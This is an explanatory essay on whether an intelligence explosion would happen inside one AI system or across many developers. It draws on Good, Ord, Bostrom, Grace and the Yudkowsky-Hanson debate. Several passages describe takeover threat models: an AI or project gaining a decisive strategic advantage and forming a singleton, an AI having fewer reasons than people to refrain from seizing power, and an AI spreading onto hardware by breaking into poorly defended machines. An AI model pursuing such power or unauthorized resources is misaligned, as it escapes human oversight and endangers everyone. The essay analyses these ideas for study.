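# Would an intelligence explosion happen inside one AI system or across the work that AI systems produce?

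## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for one to be contained or spread out

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI does part of the work of building better AI. Each improved AI does that work faster or better, which helps build a stronger successor. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly define "rapid" as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. An intelligence explosion is still hypothetical, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the field is divided over whether one could happen at all.

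People who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about where it would happen. Some picture a single AI system, or a single company, improving so fast that no others can keep up. Others picture improvement spread across a whole economy of AI systems, tools, data and published results, with people guiding much of it.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

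1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition in the last step implicit. Good also left open how much better each machine would be than the one before and how long each redesign would take. Most of the modern argument about speed concerns those two questions.

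Good wrote about a machine, and called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, but his argument doesn't depend on there being only one. It also applies to several thousand programs that share tools and build on each other's results. If together they are better than people at designing AI, they can design better AI, and the argument proceeds as before. It requires only that each round of design work produce something that improves the next.

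Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate with one another and so act as a single machine. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

His first step also requires more than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research would be enough to start the loop, even if it were bad at everything else. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success.

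### Models, agents and the loop

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from an enormous set of numbers, its *parameters* (also called weights). Software sets these numbers during *training* by running the model on vast quantities of examples and problems and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the results. The trained parameters are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable computers can run the model.

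*Compute* means the computing hardware that developers use to build and run AI, and *training compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training one model. Training takes a large amount of calculation, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run at the leading companies can last three months or more.

An *AI agent* is a model inside other software, often called a harness, that lets it act in a series of steps. It can run code, read the output, decide what to try next and pass parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own staff's move from chatbots to agents in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code out of a chatbot by hand. By 2026, they were giving agents hours of work at a time.

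*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make even better AI. Authors differ on how much of the work people can do before the term no longer applies. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Ord applies it whether people still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Ord's usage is more helpful for asking where an explosion would happen, because Anthropic's definition excludes human direction from the start.

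The word "self" can also mislead, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code, which is only one possible route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the loop can equally run through a mixture of agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure.

### Four questions that people run together

When someone calls an explosion "local" or "distributed", they may be answering any of four questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

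How many parties have to take part in an intelligence explosion depends partly on the kind of improvement involved. Ord lists several forms the self-improvement loop could take: an AI might fine-tune its own parameters, modify its own harness, make the training of the next model cheaper or more effective, or design better chips. Fine-tuning could all happen inside one data centre. Better chips involve factories and suppliers, and Chan and colleagues stress that manufacturing and construction cycles last years.

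Gains also differ in where they are stored. Some are stored in a model's parameters, where they benefit whoever has the file. Others are stored in outputs that outlast the run that made them, such as a training method, a dataset, a proof or a debugging tool. A rival who reads about a training method can use it on a different model. But outputs can be kept secret too, so others may not have access to a gain they could use.

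Who or what directs the work, by choosing the goals and judging the results, is another separate issue. Anthropic reports that its staff still supply the goal but often no longer need to supply the method. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly describes people in the industry selecting research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. An AI could do nearly all the labour of improvement under close direction, or do only a small share of it but make the important decisions.

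The last question is who would hold power. Chan and colleagues worry that an explosion would erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, because those checks work only while no party can vastly out-think the rest. They add that spreading capabilities to others could help preserve them. In 1962, Good wanted there eventually to be a single machine under the control of the United Nations, which would concentrate the intelligence in one place but share authority over it among many governments.

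An explosion is *contained* if one system or one developer does the improving and holds the gains. (The word doesn't refer here to keeping an AI locked up.) It is *distributed* if many systems, organisations and people do so. Both terms cover the questions about work and storage, but not those about direction and power.

### One improvement, three outcomes

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a company finds a way to cut training time by 10%, so a run that used to take 100 days takes 90 and produces an equally good model.

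Suppose the agent controls enough of the company's computers to continue its own training, and uses the method on itself. Or suppose it reports the method to the company's engineers, who test it, keep it secret and add it to their next training run. Or suppose the company publishes the method, and every developer in the world adopts it.

| | The AI trains itself with it | The developer's engineers use it | Every developer uses it |
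|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the improving done? | In one system | In one company, by AI and staff together | At many developers |
| Where is the gain stored? | In the AI's own parameters | In private training code, then in the next model's parameters | In a public paper and code, then in many models' parameters |
| Who directs the work? | The AI | The engineers | Each developer's own staff |
| Who gains power? | The AI, or whoever can still control it | The company | No developer relative to the others |

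The middle column is the one that confuses people. If that company repeated the loop many times, the result would be a contained explosion, even though no AI had rewritten itself and people had approved every change. If the engineers then began approving whatever the agent proposed without careful review, the agent would be directing the research, though the work would still happen in the same building and the gains would sit in the same files. Only one answer in the column would change, or perhaps two if the company no longer really controlled what it owns.

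Power can still collect in a few hands when an improvement spreads widely, as the published method does. With that method, a developer with 1,000 machines can do what used to take about 1,111, and one with 10 machines can do what used to take about 11. The large developer still has a hundred times the small one's capacity. If some dangerous or lucrative capability requires more than a certain amount of training, the shared method might let the large developer reach it while the small one remains well short.

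An explosion takes more than a single 10% saving, whoever has it. The AI produced by the faster training must find the next improvement, which produces an AI that finds another, and so on. When the AI trains itself, the next discovery comes from the same system, but with the published method it might come from any developer's AI, or from a university group that has never met the original discoverers. The field as a whole can therefore keep repeating this cycle even if no single participant is improving itself very much.

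### Speed is a different matter from location

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers usually describe takeoffs as fast or slow. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that these labels confuse how smooth the growth is with how soon it comes, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve. Neither pair of terms describes where the growth happens.

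Ord's analysis helps explain why. The speed of the loop depends on how much each pass adds and how long the pass takes, which he calls the *generation time*. Both quantities can be defined without specifying who or what completes the pass.

An intelligence explosion can be fast or slow whether it is contained or distributed. Suppose every round makes AI 10% better at AI research and takes 5% less time than the one before. If the first round takes a month, all the rounds together, however many there are, fit inside 20 months. If the first takes a year, they fit inside 20 years. In practice the rounds would stop getting shorter at some point, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round could come arbitrarily close to zero. If the first round takes a month and the work is spread across fifty developers who publish everything, each picking up where another left off, the explosion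 is fast and distributed. If the first round takes a year and all the work happens inside one secretive company while the rest of the field stands still, the explosion is contained and, by the standards of this debate, slow. With the speeds swapped, the distributed explosion would be the slow one and the contained explosion the fast one.

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion can also disagree about whether one project could come to dominate. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts several well-known views by whether they involve an intelligence explosion, whether one project suddenly jumps ahead of everyone else combined, and whether one project gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose view is often called "slow takeoff", and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, both expect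 an explosion without a sudden jump, but only Kokotajlo allows for a decisive strategic advantage. The page's notes describe his combination as "a little weird" because a project with such an advantage could probably turn it into a large technical lead soon afterwards. That may be right, but it would make the combination unstable rather than incoherent.

The location can also change over time. *Soft-hard takeoff* considers a scenario in which AI improves gradually to somewhat below human level, then takes off suddenly once it crosses some threshold.

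Speed can still affect where an intelligence explosion happens. Ord argues that a faster loop widens the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the invented example, a rival four months behind a developer with monthly rounds is four rounds behind at the start, and the leader's AI is about 46% better at research. With yearly rounds, the same four months is a third of a round, and the leader's AI is only about 3% better. But this assumes that the leader keeps its gains to itself. If the rival can read each improvement the week it appears, being four months behind hardly matters at any speed.

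### The main positions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, describes a single project that overtakes the world after a "crossover", the point after which the system's improvement comes mostly from its own actions. He also allows for a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later writers who have today's AI companies in mind, expect one system or one developer to get far ahead of all the others. Robin Hanson, an economist, expects improvement to come from a great many sources across the economy, and Christiano expects very rapid growth with many competitors close together. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, holds that AI improves through the tools and results that many AI systems produce, without any single system improving itself. Other writers treat intelligence as a property of groups and institutions, and expect it to grow there.

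## Bostrom's account of a single project that overtakes the world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known case for an intelligence explosion inside one AI system. In his scenario, a project builds a machine about as capable as a person. People improve the machine, with growing help from the machine itself, until it does most of the improving. It then improves so quickly that rivals a few months behind never catch up, and whoever controls it (or the machine, if nobody does) can dictate what happens to everyone else. Each step could fail separately, and Bostrom hedges most of them.

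### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general areas of thought. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by about as much as people are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees.

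Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. None is smarter than the geniuses we've had, but new ideas would appear very quickly. Bostrom adds that with better communication, the inhabitants might eventually merge into one mind.

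Bostrom argues that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two, and could do so sooner than people could create any of them starting from today. Their direct abilities differ, however. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers help most with work that splits into separately checkable parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a mind of higher quality. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. The three kinds are therefore interchangeable only in the long run, which matters because the rest of his argument depends on timing.

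Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, compares one fast mind with many minds working together in *Superintelligence 5*. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. She suspects that a fast mind can match a comparable collective at nearly everything, because it devotes less effort to communication between its parts. The exception she can think of is tasks that benefit from a group's varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

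One participant in the group doubted that MegaEarth would achieve much. By this participant's unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so adding scientists had added almost nothing. The participant blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. I wouldn't put much weight on the count, but the disagreement about the cause of the decline matters because bad organisation would hold back only collectives, whereas a shortage of easy discoveries would also hold back a single fast mind.

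### Why organisations get only a supporting role

Bostrom counts firms, academic communities and whole countries as collective intelligences. He also thinks humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors, thanks to language, writing, printing and a population at least a thousand times larger than in the Pleistocene. He suggests that by Pleistocene standards we may already be close to a superintelligence.

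Bostrom doesn't expect better organisations to cause a fast takeoff, because organisations improve too slowly. People put a vast amount of effort into making them work better, and he estimates that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2% a year, capacity takes about 35 years to double. Circumstances also keep changing, so an organisation needs constant reform just to avoid getting worse. He argues that even a radical improvement could produce only a slow takeoff while people run the organisations at human speed. He expects better networks and organisations to help mainly by speeding up science, including the science that leads to AI.

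But this argument is about human organisations. A company whose AI agents do most of the work doesn't have to operate at human speed, and it would fall under AI in Bostrom's classification. In an endnote to his discussion of organisations, he sets aside the possibility of digital minds multiplying the world's population many times over, because that would be a route through AI or brain emulation.

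Bostrom expects digital minds to make unusually good collectives. Copies of one program could share a single goal, and a billion of them could pool their memories every hour, so that each copy knew everything the others had just learned. The "single project" in his account could therefore contain an enormous collective, which counts as single because its members share a goal or an owner.

### The formula and the crossover

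Bostrom measures a takeoff against two fixed levels of ability. The *human baseline* is what a representative adult in a developed country could do with the information and tools available there in 2014. The *civilization baseline* is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity at that time. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which is far above the civilization baseline.

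The pace in between depends on two quantities:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort put into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is 10, ten units of effort raise intelligence by one unit. The effort can come from the system itself, the project's staff, or the rest of the world. The crossover comes when the system's own effort exceeds everyone else's combined.

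Bostrom gives no units and calls the expression "merely qualitative", but made-up numbers help to show how it behaves. Suppose that the staff and the rest of the world together supply a constant effort of 10, the system supplies effort equal to its own intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Then

dI/dt = (10 + I) / 10

and if *I* starts at 1, the solution is I(t) = 11e^(t/10) − 10.

| Time | Intelligence | System's share of the effort | Intelligence if the system contributed nothing |
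|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 11 |
| 20 | 71 | 88% | 21 |

The system's contribution bends the curve upwards from the start, so there is no abrupt change at the crossover, which comes at about t = 6. Growth then approaches a steady rate, with intelligence doubling about every seven units of time. By t = 20, the system is more than three times as intelligent as it would have been without its own contribution.

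These numbers are based on the generous assumptions that each point of intelligence immediately supplies a full point of useful effort, that nobody has to wait for experiments to finish or new computers to arrive, and that the last improvement is exactly as hard as the first.

Bostrom also works through a case in which improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, with recalcitrance falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Constant outside effort then doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Once the system's own effort matches the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months from that point, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom offers the case as an illustration rather than a forecast, and he expects physical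 limits to intervene before capacity becomes infinite.

### Would improvement be easy at human level?

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low once a machine reaches human level. The project may have lacked one key insight, and the machine could jump well past human level when somebody finds it. People may also misjudge how close a machine is to human level. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so a machine that has looked stupid for years might cross it in about a month.

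The third reason is what Bostrom calls an *overhang*, a reserve of some resource that becomes useful all at once. He imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed. Within a few weeks it would master the contents of the Library of Congress. Hardware could be another reserve. If the first human-level program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy enough hardware to scale it up by a factor of thousands.

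In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on this part of the book, Grace asks why such reserves would still be there. A developer trying to reach human level would use every available source of improvement. It would be odd to build a machine that could read very fast and not have it read most of the internet before reaching that level, or to leave cheap hardware unbought if more of it helped. Each reserve can also provide only a one-off gain.

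Another participant replied that a machine below human level might be unable to use these resources at all, perhaps because it can't really read until it suddenly gains the ability. But the same participant conceded that this sudden change would then need an explanation.

Events since 2014 have favoured Grace's view on written content, since language models absorbed a large part of the internet's text while they were still bad at most things. The evidence on hardware is less clear, because a company that uses a whole data centre for a three-month training run can then use the same machines to run many copies of the finished model. That reserve of hardware does become available all at once, although it is still a one-time gain.

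Bostrom's argument doesn't depend entirely on low recalcitrance, since rapidly growing effort could make up for improvement getting harder. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines what happens if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance in the worked example is 10 + I instead of 10, it cancels out the effort, which is also 10 + I, and intelligence rises by one unit per unit of time. The system reaches the crossover at t = 9. By t = 20 it supplies about two-thirds of the effort but its intelligence is only 21, so a machine can do most of the work of improving itself without an explosion.

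Bostrom does consider the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence, although Benthall writes that he doesn't mention it. Bostrom notes that developers often make the easiest improvements first, and argues that a fast takeoff could happen even with "moderately increasing" recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. As an example of a moderate increase, suppose all the effort comes from the system and recalcitrance grows with the square root of intelligence. Intelligence then grows with the square of time, so its growth keeps speeding up in absolute terms while its percentage growth rate falls. If recalcitrance grows faster than intelligence, progress slows down.

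To argue that recalcitrance really would be high, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of any general improvement in intelligence. He models a system that updates its beliefs on evidence by Bayes' rule, and identifies four ways it could improve:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfectly accurate.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
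- It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without using data.
- It could get better data, which means interacting with the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far through self-modification alone. But we can learn little from a limit on accuracy or speed without knowing how far below it the system starts, which Benthall doesn't estimate. Bostrom's project can also buy computers and collect data, as well as rewrite its own code. Benthall allows for this and says his argument isn't decisive, but he points out that the cost of hardware and data depends on the system's surroundings. That seems to me the more useful part of his paper, because a project that keeps needing outside resources is less self-contained than one that can improve by thinking.

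### Could one project outwork the world?

Bostrom expects the effort put into improving the leading system to grow in two phases. At first, people supply most of the added effort, because a machine that reaches human level attracts researchers, money and hardware. After the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine supplies most of it, and each gain in the machine's ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

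Grace thinks the link between these phases is the most controversial part of the argument. To get from human level to the crossover within minutes to years, either growth must already be explosive before the crossover or the crossover must be close. She finds the chapter too qualitative to establish either. The effort going into particular projects increases all the time, she notes, without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of what they need. (Hanson's review of the book also criticises the idea of one project quickly matching the capacity of the world.)

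In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement would save 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement would come only about 1.0005 times as fast. To approach the crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff depend on, from organising their thoughts to driving their cars, and improve all of it at once.

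The worked example is very sensitive to how much useful effort each point of intelligence supplies. If each point supplies only a hundredth of a point of effort, with recalcitrance back at a constant 10 and everything else unchanged, the system's intelligence at t = 20 is 21.2, barely above the 21 it would have reached with no contribution of its own. The crossover comes at about t = 692 instead of t = 6.

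AI research might be a more favourable case than web search, since an AI that can do research contributes to much more of the job. But in 2014 Bostrom had no measurements of how much more it would contribute.

Grace also questions whether a surge of interest speeds up progress as much as Bostrom supposes. She looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This was an informal check of a single technology, so it shows only that the effect can't be taken for granted.

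Bostrom's historical example of one project outweighing the rest of the world is the Manhattan Project, which gathered a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to build the atomic bomb. But the US government built that capacity by recruiting existing experts, while Bostrom's machine would have to generate most of its own capacity.

It is also unclear what counts as "the system". In an endnote, Bostrom considers an AI that is good at improving a second AI, which is good at improving the first. He suggests treating them as parts of one larger system. That's reasonable if both belong to the same project, but if they belong to competing companies that read each other's papers, it would classify a distributed explosion as a single self-improving system. This larger system could pass the crossover while neither company came close alone, and neither would gain the lead over the other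 that Bostrom's next step requires.

Even a project working in complete isolation starts with computers, trained staff and scientific ideas that the rest of the world produced over centuries. Bostrom acknowledges this, but his formula includes only continuing help. At the crossover, a project could therefore carry on mostly by itself, but it need not have produced most of what went into the machine.

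### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom divides takeoffs by how long they last. A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a *moderate* one months or years, and a *slow* one decades or centuries. He doesn't rule out a slow takeoff but considers it less likely than a fast or moderate one. He treats how much of the world economy takes part as a separate question.

In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before another began. In a slow one, several projects would probably take off at the same time. A moderate takeoff could go either way, but Bostrom shows how a modest head start might be enough. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month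 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

Bostrom estimates realistic head starts from six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gap between first and second ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The second country built a fission bomb 49 months after the first. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He admits that the laggards often benefited from espionage and public information, and that just seeing that something is possible can help a rival.

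Bostrom expects imitation to become harder if the gap grows large enough, because the leader's latest work may depend on earlier advances that the follower doesn't have. An AI may also keep secrets better than a company can, because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. But he notes that someone could steal a whole AI by copying it onto a portable drive.

A project whose lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage could use that lead to create a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI, a democratic world government, or a strong set of global rules that includes its own means of enforcement.

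A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to gain a decisive advantage, but it did not conquer the world. War would have been almost unthinkably destructive, and the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control failed when Stalin rejected it.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI might have fewer reasons than people do to hold back from seizing power. People tend to avoid staking everything on a gamble, follow moral rules that forbid certain acts, and worry about what would follow a coup. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then do the same to the other twenty-five. A unified AI wouldn't face this risk of betrayal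 from within, though a group of people controlling the AI still might.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The formula describes only intelligence, so Bostrom needs some such assumption to conclude that a very capable machine would become dominant. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that when design skill can't replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. A three-month lead in intelligence is much less useful if applying it requires a year of building and testing.

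Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration", a marked change from the precautionary stance of his 2014 book. The article's title sums up the approach as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth". But a developer can slow down at the end without being overtaken only if it has a large enough lead or its rivals agree to slow down too.

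## The case that one system or one developer would pull ahead

Bostrom hedged on how long a takeoff would last and whether it would leave a single winner. But six years before his book, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a blog debate with Robin Hanson that one AI would improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up. He was imagining a program that rewrote its own code. In more recent versions of the argument, a company uses millions of copies of its best model to do AI research. Some of Yudkowsky's reasons apply to these versions better than others.

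### What Yudkowsky predicted

In a December 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. The result would be one AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with molecular precision. The AI might start on it by ordering custom proteins online from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours.

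He nicknamed this "FOOM". His argument depends less on the hours and weeks than it seems to, since he wrote ten days later that it would still hold if a FOOM took two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 consecutive steps in a week and 10^17 in two years, and he considered either a great deal of thinking. His timescales also left out the years of human work needed to bring an AI to the point where it could take over its own improvement.

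Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own thinking processes. He objected when people applied it to humanity inventing farming or science, so his usage is much narrower than the one in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

### Thinking that pays for more thinking

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money, the total received grows linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner uses the money to buy more bonds, the total compounds. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential curve.

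People have used knowledge to gain more knowledge for thousands of years, developing science and then computers, but they have not used any of it to redesign the brain that natural selection gave them. An AI that could do AI research would be able to use what it learned to redesign itself.

A system that can improve itself won't necessarily keep improving. That depends mainly on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) can optimise its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but then find nothing more to optimise. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled.

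Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this quantity *k*, borrowing the symbol for the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. In the first artificial reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from decaying fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

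Better code and rented computers would bring an AI immediate returns, while a new chip factory would take much longer. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the original stake more than 6,000 times, so an AI that could get it would have little reason to wait twelve months for a hundredfold return. This starts to favour growth in a single place, because an AI could make improvements that need no factory without relying on suppliers or anyone else.

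But Yudkowsky has to assume that the AI won't run out of quick improvements before it becomes far more capable than people. He doesn't estimate *k*, and he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

Yudkowsky claimed in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a self-improving AI would either stall or race ahead. He thought steady improvement at a pace people could follow was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One commenter objected that *m* in his equation can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff while also saying that nobody could predict the path mathematically. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

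The second commenter had a good answer to this. People do all the early work on an AI, and it depends on human industry for some time afterwards, so its progress would begin on a human timescale rather than at a random speed. Progress has stayed on that timescale so far. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years of AI progress as rapid but largely steady, even as AI has taken over more of the research. Yudkowsky could reply that AI still isn't doing enough of the work for its own improvements to have their full effect. His forecast could then still be right, but the range of outcomes between stalling and racing ahead looks wider than he expected.

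### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns could be large is human evolution. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and by his 2008 figure we share 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees. Yet only humans build computers, and four chimpanzees together can't match one person's abilities. A modest set of changes to the brain seems to have produced an enormous increase in ability.

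In 2008 he wrote that the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold at which intelligence suddenly becomes far more powerful, because many small adaptations could have accumulated over a few million years.

Yudkowsky is more confident that improvement didn't get drastically harder on the way to human intelligence, and he sees no reason why it should start to do so exactly at that level. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the step before. It also kept making brains larger while it improved how they worked, even though the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, more efficient brains could have shrunk and freed energy for other uses. Instead, better brain design seems to have made a larger brain more worthwhile.

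Human intelligence may have evolved through luck, and we could overlook this because nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Yudkowsky answers with a result about lockpickers. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, the very unlikely steps in our evolution should be spread widely across Earth's history. The step from early hominids to us took too little time to be one of them.

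Engineers don't search for designs the way natural selection does, though, so progress could get harder for them at different points. Some of the gap between chimpanzees and people also comes from our ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. Yudkowsky lists how much of the gap to credit to brains and how much to accumulated knowledge as an open problem. If most of the credit belongs to shared knowledge, the ape comparison is much weaker evidence that a single machine would pull ahead.

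The comparison also depends on whether others could share the gains. Chimpanzees fell behind humans because the genes for better brains never reached them. Yudkowsky contrasts this with China, which could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Partly for that reason, its economy was growing at about 8% a year when he wrote, compared with 3% for Australia's. Improvements built on one another in both cases, but the leader pulled away only in the first.

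### An AI that can open itself up

People can't replace the way their memory works. Yudkowsky argues that an AI can, and that if it finds a better method for storing and retrieving memories and adopts it, everything it does afterwards benefits, including its search for the next improvement.

An AI could also add hardware much faster than brains evolve. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. Each later improvement to its code would run on all that hardware. Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook.

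This argument assumes that the AI can understand what it is changing. An early commenter on *Hard Takeoff* doubted that it could. The commenter expected a working AI to consist of a fairly small program, already well optimised by people, and a vast number of learned values. The AI might be no better at understanding those values than we are at understanding our own neurons. The commenter concluded that "the 'self' part might not work", though the AI could still build a better successor.

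Today's models look much like that description. Their developers can read the training code, but most of the ability is in parameters that nobody can improve just by editing them. Another commenter replied that building a better successor is enough. That keeps the loop going, but it fits Yudkowsky's picture less well, because training a successor takes data, experiments and many computers, which is closer to running a laboratory than to editing a file.

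### Why the leader would keep its lead

Yudkowsky's case also depended on one AI's improvements not spreading to the others. In 2008 he saw almost no exchange between the AI programs of the day. Developers might share raw data, but each system did its own learning. He argued that even two AIs with identical code would form separate internal concepts of an apple when they first saw one, and their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages. Sharing would be harder still between systems with different designs. He made an exception for a family of AIs built on the same code and designed to share what they learn.

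By 2013 he was presenting the local and global outcomes as two extremes with many possible combinations in between. At the local extreme, a few secretive projects have incompatible designs, and a seven-day lead grows into a very large one. At the global extreme, many similar AIs sell improvements to one another, and each gets most of its progress from outside. He leaned towards the local extreme, chiefly because he expected the returns to be very large. In an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, somebody finds a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later, which is too soon for any rival to find the same trick.

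With smaller returns, his case for a single winner would depend much more on incompatible designs and well-kept secrets.

Yudkowsky thought it would count against his view if researchers used huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it still lacked the insight to redesign itself. He thought this was unlikely, but language models have followed something close to this path. He also predicted that such an AI couldn't continue smoothly past the level of a very smart person without an explosion, and that prediction is still unresolved.

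### From one program to a company's research staff

The best-known early statement of the newer version of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI would need to automate only AI research, not everything. A company with a model as good as its own researchers could run many copies of it on the computers it already had. He imagined hundreds of millions of copies making a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. The copies would propose ideas, run experiments and train the next model, much as the company's human staff do now, so no program would have to understand and rewrite itself.

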